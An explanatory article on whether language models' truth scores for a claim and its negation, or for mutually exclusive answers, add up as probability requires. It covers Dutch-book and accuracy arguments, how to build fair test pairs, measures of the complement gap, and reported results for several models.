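# Do a language model's truth judgments add up? Testing them with negations and mutually exclusive answers

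## What should a model's truth judgments add up to, and why?

A language model is a program that takes in a text and computes, for every token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Researchers use these probabilities to measure how far a model favours a factual claim. They show the model the claim, ask whether it is true, and compare the probability of "true" with the probability of "false". This is a truth query, and the probability of "true" is the model's truth score for the claim. If a truth score is a degree of belief, so that 0.8 means the model is 80 per cent sure, then the scores of related claims have to be consistent. For example, nobody can sensibly be 80 per cent sure that one lake is deeper than another and 50 per cent sure that it is not, and we can see this inconsistency without knowing anything about the lakes.

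### One prompt is not a test

The truth score's other name, P(True), comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The researchers prompted a model with a question, a proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False", and read off the probability of each option. They were mostly interested in answers that the model itself had produced, but the method doesn't depend on where an answer came from, so the name can be used for the truth score of any claim.

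A truth score comes from the model's distribution over next tokens before it writes anything, whereas a stated probability is a number, such as "80%", that the model writes out by sampling from such distributions. The two can differ for the same claim, so evidence about one doesn't necessarily apply to the other. Kadavath and colleagues also tried stated probabilities, but for a slightly different purpose. They trained models to output their confidence that they could answer a question, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

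Let A be the claim that Lake Baikal is deeper than Lake Tanganyika, and suppose that after the truth query a model puts 0.60 on "true" and 0.15 on "false". (These figures are invented.) The remaining 0.25 is spread over other tokens, such as "yes" or a line break. The usual remedy is to discard the remainder and divide:

truth score = P("true") / (P("true") + P("false")) = 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses this formula for its token-based measure of confidence. We can call it single-query normalization, since everything in it comes from one prompt. After the division, "true" has 0.8 and "false" has 0.2. The two values always sum to one because of the formula, whatever the model computed.

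Testing whether the judgments add up requires a second prompt. Suppose we give the same model the negation, "Lake Baikal is not deeper than Lake Tanganyika", and it gives 0.45 to "true" and 0.45 to "false", so its truth score is 0.5. The model's confidence in not-A could now be 0.2, from the word "false" in the first prompt, or 0.5, from the word "true" in the second. Arithmetic within a single prompt can't reveal or remove this conflict. Removing it requires joint normalization, which adjusts the scores from several prompts together until they obey the required sum. There are several rules for doing this, and they give different results.

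Mutually exclusive answers raise the same difficulty. In a multiple-choice prompt with lettered options, the letters share one distribution over next tokens, so their probabilities cannot exceed one in total. Kadavath and colleagues observe that a model can do well in this format just by comparing the options it is shown. As a first test of whether models could judge each answer independently, they replaced the last option with "none of the above", and accuracy and calibration both fell markedly. This evidence is indirect, since the new wording may itself have confused the models, but it is a reason not to assume that separate judgments would add up just because multiple-choice probabilities do. Testing that requires asking about each answer in its own prompt.

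### The two sums

Philosophers call the strength of a belief a credence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) explains, and by convention measure it from 0 to 1. A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. Two of those laws matter here. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives them, a logical truth has probability 1, and if two claims are incompatible, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

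A and not-A are incompatible, and "A or not-A" is a logical truth. So for a negation pair, a claim together with its denial,

P(A) + P(not-A) = 1.

In the example, the model's scores for A and not-A sum to 1.3, so its complement gap, P(A) + P(not-A) - 1, is 0.3. The gap is negative when the scores sum to less than 1.

The rule is looser for rival answers. Consider the claims "the deepest lake in the world is Baikal", "the deepest lake in the world is Tanganyika" and "the deepest lake in the world is Superior". They are mutually exclusive, meaning that at most one is true, so a model's credences in them must sum to no more than one. The sum can be lower, say 0.7, because the deepest lake could be one that isn't on the list. If we add "the deepest lake in the world is some other lake" and ignore ties, the list also becomes exhaustive, meaning that at least one claim must be true. The credences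 must then sum to exactly one, so a total of 0.7 would be an error.

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) restates a result of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which shows that these sum rules capture everything coherence requires. If every possible pattern of truth values is written with 1 for true and 0 for false, the coherent credences are exactly the weighted averages of those patterns. A negation pair has two patterns, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their weighted averages are the pairs of non-negative numbers that sum to one. Three mutually exclusive claims that could all be false have four patterns, one for each claim being true and (0, 0, 0) for none being true. Their weighted averages are all the triples of non-negative numbers that sum to at most one.

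That completeness holds only within a single pair or list, not across them. For example, someone might assign a probability of 0.4 to a die landing on six and 0.6 to it not landing on six, then 0.3 to an even number and 0.7 to an odd one. Both pairs sum to one, but six is an even number, so rolling a six can't be more likely than rolling an even number. A model could pass every negation test and still be incoherent in this way.

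### Why obey them? The bets

The older of the two standard arguments comes from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it in passing in the 1920s, and de Finetti, who worked it out in the 1930s. It treats a credence as a price. For someone with credence 0.8 in A, 80 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if A is true and nothing otherwise. Some philosophers, as Easwaran notes in *Dr. Truthlove* (2015), hold that a credence is just a disposition to trade at certain prices. Others think of it as a state of mind that guides such trades.

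Now suppose the same person has credence 0.5 in not-A, and so will pay 50 cents for a ticket on not-A. Buying both tickets costs them $1.30. Exactly one ticket wins, so they get back $1.00 and lose 30 cents however deep the lakes are. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If the two credences had summed to 0.7, the opponent would have bought both tickets instead of selling them, paid 70 cents and collected a dollar. The converse also holds: if the prices sum to exactly one, no combination of bets on the pair brings a sure loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lehman and Kemeny proved this independently in 1955. The argument needs the converse, because without it a person whose credences summed to one might still face a sure loss.

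By the same reasoning, a low total is harmless when the answers are exclusive but not exhaustive. An opponent who buys all three lake tickets for 70 cents isn't guaranteed a profit, because all three might pay nothing.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the argument to measure how incoherent a model's probabilities are. They treat the probabilities as prices, cap the total stake at one dollar, and compute the largest profit that an opponent could guarantee. If a model assigns 0.8 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation, the opponent stakes 50 cents on each ticket and is sure of 15 cents, half the complement gap. Their mathematics also implies that 0.15 is the smallest change that would make the probabilities coherent, measured by whichever moves more, and the resulting pair is 0.65 and 0.35. Since the calculation needs only the probabilities and the logical relations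 between the events, it works for questions that nobody can yet answer.

As an argument about how one ought to believe, though, the betting argument has known weaknesses. A person can decline to bet. More awkwardly, incoherence seems to allow sure gains as well as sure losses, since someone who got to sell both tickets at 80 and 50 cents would make 30 cents for certain. The philosopher Alan Hájek answers that people should accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. This does seem to solve the second problem, because a coherent person who values the tickets at 65 and 35 cents would also gladly sell them at 80 and 50, and so loses no opportunity by being coherent. But it still seems strange to criticise a belief because it exposes someone to losing money, particularly when no one is offering any bets.

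### Why obey them? The errors

The second argument leaves money out. Score each credence by its squared distance from the truth, where truth counts as 1 and falsity as 0, and add up the penalties. For 0.8 and 0.5, if A is true, the total is (1 - 0.8)² + (0 - 0.5)² = 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. Compare the coherent pair 0.65 and 0.35:

| Credence in A, in not-A | Squared error if A is true | Squared error if A is false |
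|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| 0.65, 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 |

The coherent pair, 0.65 and 0.35, is closer to the truth overall than 0.8 and 0.5, whichever lake is deeper. Decision theorists say that the coherent pair dominates the incoherent one.

The improvement is 0.045 in each row, which follows from the geometry. The two credences are the coordinates of a point in a square. The coherent pairs form the diagonal between the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), which represent the two ways the facts could turn out. The perpendicular from (0.8, 0.5) meets this diagonal at (0.65, 0.35). By Pythagoras' theorem, moving to that point reduces the squared distance to either corner by the same amount, the squared length of the perpendicular. This equals half the square of the complement gap, or 0.3² / 2 = 0.045. The improvement is therefore certain, but it is tiny for small gaps. A gap of 0.02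 gives an improvement of 0.0002.

De Finetti discovered the result for squared error, and in 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used accuracy to argue that credences ought to obey the probability laws. Predd and colleagues proved the result for every proper scoring rule that meets a continuity condition, when the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each claim. A rule is proper if people minimize their expected penalty by reporting their actual credence. Squared error is proper. For example, someone whose credence is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 if they report 0.6, and 0.2425 if they report 0.65. Predd and colleagues showed that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set gets a lower penalty however the facts turn out, and that no other set does at least as well as a coherent set in every case. A later paper, *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results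 for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), shows that the total penalty need not be a sum of penalties for each claim.

The requirement that the penalty be proper is the part of the argument most open to challenge. If absolute error replaces squared error, the coherent pair loses its advantage, because both pairs then have a penalty of 0.7 if A is true and 1.3 if A is false. One reply is that absolute error is a poor measure of credences because it rewards exaggeration. Under it, a person with credence 0.6 lowers their expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47 by announcing 0.65. This seems a good reply, but it means that the argument rests on a view about what closeness to the truth is, as Easwaran points out, and not on the probability laws alone.

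The theorem guarantees only that some coherent pair is better, not that every one is. For 0.8 and 0.5, the coherent pairs that are better whether A is true or false are those with a credence in A between about 0.62 and 0.667. Dividing each score by their sum, perhaps the most obvious repair, gives 0.615 and 0.385, just outside that range. Both arguments were also made for people, who bet and hold beliefs, and it is an open question whether they apply to a language model at all.

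### Coherent, calibrated, true

Coherent credences can still be badly wrong, because coherence concerns only how credences relate to each other. Suppose A is true, and a model gives A 0.05 and its negation 0.95. These scores sum to one, and no one could make a Dutch book against them. Their squared error is 1.805, whereas giving A 0.8 and its negation 0.5 is incoherent but has a squared error of only 0.29. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is perfectly coherent and certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent.

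Calibration is a different property, and the one researchers measure most often. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the claims scored 0.7 are true. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by pairing each question with its correct answer and with a randomly chosen wrong answer, and asking the model about each pair separately. Their largest model was well calibrated on these pairs, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Its calibration was poor when it judged its own answers without worked examples in the prompt. The researchers suggested that if the judgments beat chance, and especially if they are calibrated, P(True) "indicates whether the model believes a response is valid".

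Calibration alone doesn't guarantee that a model's truth judgments add up. Matta and colleagues note that a measure is perfectly calibrated on the test questions if it gives every answer the same number, the model's overall accuracy. If that accuracy is 60 per cent, two rival answers to one question would each get 0.6, for a total of 1.2.

Even scores that vary with the claim can be perfectly calibrated while no negation pair sums to one. Suppose a model scores twenty pairs. In ten of them it gives the claim 0.8 and the negation 0.5, and eight of the claims are true. In the other ten it gives the claim 0.2 and the negation 0.5, and two of the claims are true. The claims are calibrated, since 80 per cent of those scored 0.8 are true and 20 per cent of those scored 0.2. The negations are too, since two are true in the first group and eight in the second, which makes ten of the twenty scored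 0.5. Yet every pair's sum misses one, by +0.3 in half the pairs and -0.3 in the rest. These gaps average zero, as they must for any calibrated scores, because exactly half the statements in a set of negation pairs are true and the scores must therefore average 0.5.

In practice, more coherent models may still be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar asked fifteen recent models for probabilities about the next day's stock returns and ranked the models by guaranteed profit and by mean squared error. The rankings largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although the profit varied about a hundredfold between models and the squared error only from 0.197 to 0.216. The study covers one domain and uses only stated probabilities. It also compares different models, and a better model might well be both more coherent and more accurate without one causing the other, so the correlation does not show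 how much accuracy a given model would gain if its scores were made to add up.

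## How is a fair test built and scored?

A complement gap counts against a model only if exactly one of the two claims must be true. A coherent model's scores may sum to less than one, such as 0.6, if both claims can be false, or to more than one if both can be true. In either case, the test will record an error that the model didn't make. Much of the work of building a fair test is ruling out pairs like these.

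### Writing a negation pair

The safest way to write a question and its negation is to change as little as possible between them. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked two models about short texts, each with one of three possible labels. For every label they asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", which differ only in the word "not". They avoided the shorter "Is the label not X?" because English speakers can hear it as a leading question, like "Isn't it raining?"

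The position of "not" matters when a claim contains a word like "all" or "some". The negation of "All Siberian lakes freeze in winter" is "Not all Siberian lakes freeze in winter". If a writer or program simply negates the verb, the result is "All Siberian lakes do not freeze in winter", which many readers will take to mean that none of them freeze. On that reading, both claims are false if some lakes freeze and others don't. Negating the verb in "Some lakes are salty" gives "Some lakes are not salty". Both are true, so an accurate model should score both near 1.

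Opposites cause a similar problem. "The water is hot" and "The water is cold" are both false of lukewarm water, so a coherent model can give them probabilities that total less than one. The shortfall should equal the probability that neither is true. For "even" and "odd", that probability is zero, because every whole number is one or the other. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a model that puts 0.5 on Trump being elected US president and 0.7 on someone else being elected. The total of 1.2 is certainly incoherent, because both can't happen. But the two claims aren't a true negation pair, since an election could fail to produce a president, so a total of 0.98 would not be an error.

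A claim and its negation can also share a false assumption. "The king of Switzerland plays chess" and "The king of Switzerland does not play chess" both assume that Switzerland has a king, and a sensible reader may reject both. Vague claims cause a different problem. A model may hesitate to accept either "Lake Erie is deep" or its denial, and the two prompts may also lead it to apply different standards of depth. A better question is whether the lake's average depth exceeds 15 metres. Paleka and colleagues ask about future events, and each question comes with a passage saying what would count as a "yes" and a date by which it must happen. This removes most of the vagueness, provided both questions in a pair keep the same criteria and date.

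Some claims may be neither true nor false, and if the scores for such a claim and its negation sum to less than one, that need not be a mistake. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to divide a total score of one between True, False and Neither for each claim. Suppose a claim gets 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and its negation gets 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The two True scores sum to 0.7, which is less than one by the 0.3 assigned to Neither.

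Dies and colleagues interpret Neither as suspended belief, but suspending belief in a claim is different from thinking that it has no truth value. Someone with no idea how a coin landed can have credence 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in not heads, which sum to one. A sum below one is justified only if the claim might lack a truth value. Single-query normalization would also hide the shortfall, because dropping the 0.3 and dividing by the remaining 0.7 turns 0.5 and 0.2 into 0.71 and 0.29. The simplest remedy is to leave claims that might lack a truth value out of the test.

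Finally, negating a claim that already contains a negative idea can make it confusing. One of the data sets that Li and colleagues used has the labels "yes", "no" and "maybe", which they renamed "affirmative", "negative" and "inconclusive" to avoid asking whether "the label is not no". But "not negative" is still a double negative, as is "not contradiction" in their other data set, so they repeated their main comparison without those two labels.

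Checking pairs by hand is slow, so Paleka and colleagues had one language model write the negations and used a further model call to reject any pair whose second question wasn't the negation of the first. This is practical for thousands of pairs, but it relies on a language model to recognize a negation, which is close to the ability being tested. A person therefore still needs to check a sample of the pairs.

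### Is it true, or does it follow?

Test writers can easily ask whether a text entails a claim when they want to know whether the claim is true. A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is. "Lake Baikal is in Siberia and freezes every winter" entails neither that Baikal is deeper than Tanganyika nor that it is not deeper. A perfect judge asked about each entailment gives "yes" a score near 0 both times, so the two scores add up to about 0 instead of 1.

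A text that doesn't contradict itself can't entail both a claim and its negation, so the two scores must sum to at most one. Entailment questions therefore follow the rule for exclusive answers, and the list leaves out the possibility that the text doesn't settle the matter. In a real negation pair, one claim would be that the text entails A and the other that it does not entail A.

Mohammad and Hasan (2026) tested small open-weight models on entailment questions of this kind in a workshop paper, *Coherence Under Commitment*. They took 204 examples from FOLIO, a collection of logic problems in ordinary English, each with premises and a conclusion. The premises entail the conclusion in 80 examples (labeled True), entail its negation in 62 (False), and entail neither in 62 (Uncertain). The researchers asked each model whether the conclusion followed and, in a separate prompt, whether its negation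 followed. They normalized "yes" against "no" within each prompt, then added the two "yes" scores to get what they call the commitment score.

A perfect judge would have a sum of 1 on the 142 True and False examples and 0 on the 62 Uncertain ones, for a mean of 142/204, or about 0.70.

| Judge | Mean sum | Mean excess over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.115 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.674 | 0.166 |
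| Perfect judge | 0.696 | 0 |
| Phi-2 | 1.164 | 0.195 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.698 | 0.698 |

Phi-2's mean is well above the correct one, though it would look fairly close if the target were 1. Qwen2.5-1.5B's mean is almost correct, but its mean excess of 0.166 shows that on some examples it gave far too high a total to two conclusions that can't both follow.

Mohammad and Hasan describe Qwen2.5-3B as abstaining, but it seems to have confidently answered "no" to both questions about whether something followed from the premises. They normalize "yes" against "no", so an average "yes" score of about 0.06 means an average "no" score of about 0.94. Answering "no" to both questions is correct for the 62 Uncertain examples, but for each of the other 142, one of the two answers is wrong.

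Mohammad and Hasan compute the coherence violation from the commitment score, as max(0, sum - 1), so every example from every model must fall on the same bent line. A caption in the paper calls this an algebraic identity. The line is therefore not evidence of a trade-off, although the paper's main claim is that models face a "sharp frontier" between commitment and coherence. A perfect judge has a sum of exactly 1 on every True or False example, and so has no violations.

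We can use the identity to check the paper's numbers, and one supplementary row fails. For Llama-3.2-1B, the paper reports a mean sum of 0.841 and a mean excess of 0.284, with some excess on 82.1 per cent of examples. The remaining 17.9 per cent would have to lower the mean by 0.443, but they can lower it by at most 0.179. The paper is still a good warning that if we count only totals above one as errors, a model that answers "no" to everything scores best.

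### Writing a set of answers

Lists of answers can have their own faults. "Baikal" and "Lake Baikal" are the same answer, so a model that is confident in it should score both near 1, for a total near 2. Overlapping answers have the same effect. If the question is which lake is deepest, "Baikal", "a lake in Siberia" and "a lake in Asia" are all correct. The question must also have only one correct answer, unlike "Name a lake in Siberia". These faults are especially likely when the answers come from a model's free-form responses, because it may phrase one answer in several ways. Somebody then has to merge answers that mean the same thing and rewrite or drop those that overlap.

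If the list of answers may be incomplete, a low total is not an error unless the list includes a catch-all such as "some other lake". The prompt for a catch-all has to name the listed lakes to make clear what "other" excludes. The wording may also be hard for models, as Kadavath and colleagues' trouble with "none of the above" suggests.

Li and colleagues avoid most of this by using a small closed set of labels. They tested Jev, a commercial system that returns a probability for each question, and Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary open-weight language model. They asked ten questions about each of 160 items. For each of the three labels, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether the correct label was one of the other two. The tenth was a multiple-choice question about which label applied. Every prompt defined all three labels and stated that exactly one was correct.

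When every yes/no prompt lists all the options and says that exactly one is correct, the wording of the questions requires the answers to sum to one. Jev's developer had objected that separate yes/no answers need not sum to one, because a multiple-choice question is relative to its options while a yes/no question is absolute. That objection is fair when the yes/no prompt doesn't mention the other options.

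The test is sound even when people disagree about the right label. For one item, 3 per cent of 100 human annotators chose entailment, 37 per cent neutral and 60 per cent contradiction. If there is no fact about which label is correct, and a model's score for a label instead estimates the share of people who would choose it, the scores should still sum to one because those shares do.

### Measuring the gap

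The complement gap is easy to compute for a sound pair, but choosing how to summarize several hundred gaps is harder because every summary leaves something out. Here are four invented pairs, with an arbitrage measure that the next few paragraphs explain.

| Scores for A, not-A | Signed gap | Gap beyond 0.1? | Same side of 0.5? | Arbitrage profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.50 | +0.30 | yes | no | 0.105 |
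| 0.20, 0.50 | -0.30 | yes | no | 0.105 |
| 0.54, 0.53 | +0.07 | no | yes | 0.005 |
| 0.98, 0.11 | +0.09 | no | no | 0.039 |
| All four | mean +0.04 | 50% | 25% | mean 0.064 |

The mean signed gap is only 0.04 because the two largest errors cancel. It is positive when the model is too ready to say "true" overall, and negative when it is too ready to say "false". The mean absolute gap, which ignores the signs, is 0.19. Errors can't cancel in this mean, but it doesn't show their direction. Reporting both helps because when the absolute mean is barely larger than the size of the signed mean, most of the errors point the same way.

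You can't tell from either number whether the error is in the score for the claim or the score for its negation. Li and colleagues can tell when there is a closed set of three labels, even without knowing the right answers. Exactly one label applies to each item, so coherent scores for "the label is X" must average 1/3 over the three labels, and those for "the label is not X" must average 2/3. If the first average is 0.38 and the second is 0.67, the excess comes from the positive statements.

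The absolute gap also depends on how hard the claims are. Easy claims tend to get scores like 0.99 and 0.01, which leave almost no gap, so a test made of them makes every model look consistent. To compare two systems fairly, Li and colleagues repeated their comparison using only pairs where the two systems' scores for the positive statement were within 0.10 of each other.

Counting the pairs whose gap exceeds a tolerance, such as 0.1, is simple and ignores trivial errors. But it treats a gap of 0.11 like a gap of 0.9, and it can reverse the ranking given by the mean absolute gap. In Li and colleagues' data, fewer pairs exceeded 0.1 for Qwen's stated probabilities than for Jev's probabilities, but Qwen's mean absolute gap was about twice as large.

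Anyone who turns scores into yes/no decisions mainly needs to know whether a claim and its negation both score on the same side of 0.5, since the model then accepts both or rejects both. This check flags scores of 0.54 and 0.53, whose sum is only 0.07 above 1, but not 0.99 and 0.49, whose sum is 0.48 above 1.

Paleka and colleagues object that all of these measures treat a gap of a given size the same wherever on the scale it occurs. For example, scores of 0.5 for A and 0.6 for not-A miss a total of 1 by 0.1, and so do scores of 0.89 and 0.01. But in the second pair, the score for A implies 0.11 for not-A, which is eleven times what the model gave it. That difference matters a great deal to someone insuring against a rare event.

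Paleka and colleagues' alternative also measures a guaranteed profit, as Andrews and Sarkar's does, but uses a market maker whose prices move as people trade. Andrews and Sarkar cap the stake because a bookmaker who never changed the prices could otherwise lose without limit. With the market maker, a trader who moves the price of a claim from p₀ to p₁ receives ln(p₁/p₀) dollars if the claim is true and ln((1 - p₁)/(1 - p₀)) if it is false, where a negative amount is a loss.

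Let the model's scores be 0.8 for A and 0.5 for not-A. The trader moves the price of A to p and the price of not-A to 1 - p, so that they sum to one. The total profit is

if A is true: ln(p/0.8) + ln(p/0.5)

if A is false: ln((1 - p)/0.2) + ln((1 - p)/0.5)

Raising p increases the profit if A is true and reduces it if A is false, so the guaranteed profit is largest where the two are equal. That happens when p²/0.4 = (1 - p)²/0.1, which gives p = 2/3. The profit is then ln(0.444/0.4), or about 0.105, whichever lake is deeper. For any scores a and b the same steps give

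arbitrage profit = -2 ln(√(a(1 - b)) + √((1 - a)b)).

The profit is zero exactly when a + b = 1. It is about 0.010 for 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01, though both sums are 0.1 away from 1. Paleka and colleagues fail a pair if the profit is 0.01 or more, so 0.98 and 0.11 in the table fail even though their sum is within 0.1 of 1. The profit doesn't show whether the sum is too high or too low, since it is the same for 0.8 and 0.5 as for 0.2 and 0.5. It also isn't comparable with Andrews and Sarkar's values, because their rule gives 0.15 for 0.8 and 0.5.

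When a list includes every possible answer, the obvious measure of error is total confidence (the sum of the separate scores) minus one. When the list may be incomplete, only a total above one is an error, so Mohammad and Hasan's one-sided formula is the right one. Totals are hard to compare across lists of different lengths. If a model scores every answer 0.05 too high, its total will be 0.15 too high for three answers and 0.5 too high for ten.

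### How much is noise?

Even a coherent model may not give gaps of exactly zero, because some systems return slightly different numbers for the same prompt. If these errors are random, they cancel in the signed gap but accumulate in the absolute gap. A fair test therefore needs an estimate of how large an absolute gap the errors alone would produce.

One approach is to assume an amount of noise. Paleka and colleagues consider an ideal forecaster who simulates the future 400 times and reports how often each event happened. For scores of 0.8 and 0.5, this forecaster's sum would have a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a gap of 0.3 is more than nine standard deviations from zero. The researchers chose 400 to set how strict the test is, and they say they did not estimate it from any model.

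Li and colleagues instead measure the noise by asking every question twice. Suppose a model scores A at 0.81 and then 0.79, and not-A at 0.22 and then 0.20. The gap is +0.03 in the first round and -0.01 in the second. Subtracting one gap from the other cancels the model's consistent error and leaves the noise, here 0.04. This difference contains the noise of two rounds, so its typical size is √2 times that of a single round, and dividing by √2 gives about 0.028. The average of this value over all pairs is called the repeat-noise floor. It estimates the mean absolute gap that a coherent system with the same noise would show. If the floor were 0.028, as in this example, a gap of 0.03 would barely exceed it. Jev's floor was 0.013, and its mean absolute gap was about five times that.

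The floor covers only the variation between identical prompts. A model may also react to harmless changes of wording in a consistent way, which repeating the prompt can't detect. Li and colleagues have no set of paraphrases to measure this, but they do have two descriptions of one event, "not X" and "either Y or Z". Jev's scores for these differed by 0.06 on average, about as much as its negation gap. Some of the apparent failure to handle negation may therefore be a general sensitivity to wording. A better test would include paraphrases of each claim and check whether negation causes larger discrepancies than paraphrasing does.

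### Why one test is not enough

A program that gives every claim a score of 0.5 passes every negation test but fails on exclusive answers, since four of them total 2.0. A program that gives every claim 0.25 gets the correct total of 1.0 on four exclusive and exhaustive answers, but every negation pair sums to only 0.5. Running both tests therefore rules out passing by giving every claim the same score, unless the list has exactly two answers.

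Li and colleagues point out that a system could answer 1/3 whenever it is asked whether a label applies and 2/3 whenever it is asked whether a label does not apply. It would satisfy every sum in their test without using the text. It would also be perfectly calibrated, since a third of the positive statements and two thirds of the negative ones are true.

A measure of discrimination can expose such a system if it is computed separately for each form of question. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. The system that ignores the text also gets 0.5 on the positive statements alone, but it gets 0.67 if we pool positive and negative statements, only because negative statements are true more often. Li and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of items for which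 the label with the highest score was correct. This was 63.8 per cent for Jev and 56.3 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B, where guessing would get a third.

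## Do a claim and its negation get probabilities that sum to one?

The probabilities a model gives a claim and its negation usually don't sum to one, but the size of the error depends heavily on the model and on how researchers get the probabilities from it. Li and colleagues tested one open-weight model on the same negation pairs in two ways. The sums were off by 0.29 on average using the model's truth scores, and by 0.12 using the probabilities it wrote out.

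### Truth scores

The 480 pairs came from 160 items, with one pair for each of an item's three possible labels. For the 100 items from the ChaosNLI collection, the label indicates whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. For the 60 items from PubMedQA, it indicates whether passages from a medical paper support answering "yes" to a research question, support answering "no", or leave the question open.

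The researchers required Qwen3.8-27B to answer in one word and switched off its thinking, the reasoning that many recent models write before they answer. To get a truth score, they added up the probabilities of all the likely first tokens that spelled "yes", did the same for "no", and applied single-query normalization. In a separate run, they asked the model to write out its probabilities for "yes" and "no".

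The other system is Jev, which the company TypeSafe announced in September 2026. The user supplies a text and a question and specifies whether the question is yes/no or multiple-choice. TypeSafe says it used reinforcement learning to train Jev for calibrated decisions, but it has not published the architecture. Jev gives a probability of "yes" that the model doesn't write out, so it can serve as a truth score, but outsiders can't tell whether it is a token probability. Li and colleagues work at Northeastern University in Shenyang, China, and list no affiliation with TypeSafe. They paid less than eight US cents to use Jev through OpenRouter, a public gateway.

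| Score | Mean absolute gap | Mean signed gap | Pairs off by more than 0.1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 | 19.0% | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, truth score | 0.293 | -0.264 | 66.5% | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probability | 0.122 | +0.054 | 11.9% | 47 | 10 |

Two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 would miss a sum of one by a third on average, so 0.293 is a poor result. Qwen's truth scores are far from random, though, since on the positive statements they rank the labels much as Jev's do, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The error arises because the model gives too little probability to "yes" for both a claim and its negation. In 41 per cent of the pairs it answers "no" to both. The error is worst for entailment, where the average is 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment", a total of only 0.53.

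Qwen's stated probabilities for a claim and its negation miss a sum of one by more than 0.1 less often than Jev's, but they put both claims on the same side of 0.5 in 57 pairs, against Jev's 32. This is because Qwen uses very few different numbers, with 0.95 and 0.05 making up 70 per cent of its 960 answers. A pair that gets 0.95 and 0.05 sums to exactly one, while a pair that gets 0.95 twice misses by 0.9. Qwen misses by more than 0.1 in 11.9 per cent of the 480 pairs, which is also 57, so these are almost certainly the same pairs in which it contradicts itself, whereas Jev's errors are more often small.

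Two controls make the difference between Jev's and Qwen's truth scores hard to explain away. On the 253 pairs where both systems gave similar scores to the positive statement, the mean gaps were 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen. Leaving out the labels "contradiction" and "negative", whose negations are double negatives, raised Qwen's gap to 0.385, because Qwen did best on those labels. However, the comparison covers only one language model, with its thinking off, and one wording of each question. The gap also varies with the material. Li and colleagues cite two other audits of Jev, which found gaps of 0.016 on topic classification and 0.045 on 48 examples in which Jev acted as a judge.

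Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Primitive Consistency in Jev*, ran a larger test on three models called JevK5, with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. These appear to be separate from the commercial Jev, since the researchers could read their internal activations and TypeSafe's model is closed. The test used 6,000 examples from HaluEval, a data set of responses with and without made-up content ("hallucinations"). The researchers asked each model two questions, whether a response contained a hallucination and whether it was factually correct. The mean absolute gap was 0.186 for the 2-billion-parameter model, 0.136 for the 4-billion and 0.089 for the 9-billion.

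Some of that gap may arise because the questions ask about opposites rather than a claim and its negation. A response can be factually correct and still include a detail that the supplied text doesn't support, and a model might reasonably call that detail a hallucination.

Liu and colleagues also found that the gap separated wrong decisions from right ones with an AUC of 0.91, where guessing would get 0.5. This is partly because a model that accepts two claims that can't both be true has made at least one mistake, which we can tell without knowing the facts. The gap can't reveal a mistake when the model's answers are consistent with each other.

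The link is weaker when we compare models. On a second set of 6,000 examples, the gap fell from 0.136 for the 4-billion-parameter model to 0.086 for the 9-billion one, but accuracy on a multiple-choice version of the question didn't improve (71.8 and 71.2 per cent).

### Stated probabilities

Early tests of stated probabilities used forecasting questions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were inconsistent on simple checks such as negation. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues tested models on pairs made up of a claim and its negation, 200 based on prediction-market questions and 300 on news articles. A model failed a pair if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed 58 per cent of the market pairs and 52 per cent of the news pairs.

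But o1-mini did almost as badly when the second question only paraphrased the first, failing 56 and 53 per cent of those pairs. Much of its trouble with negation may therefore have come from a general inconsistency in its answers.

The negation check was also an unreliable guide to accuracy. Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, those with larger violations tended to have larger squared errors on the market questions (a correlation of 0.60) but smaller ones on the news questions (-0.36). Both correlations are weak evidence because the set of forecasters was small.

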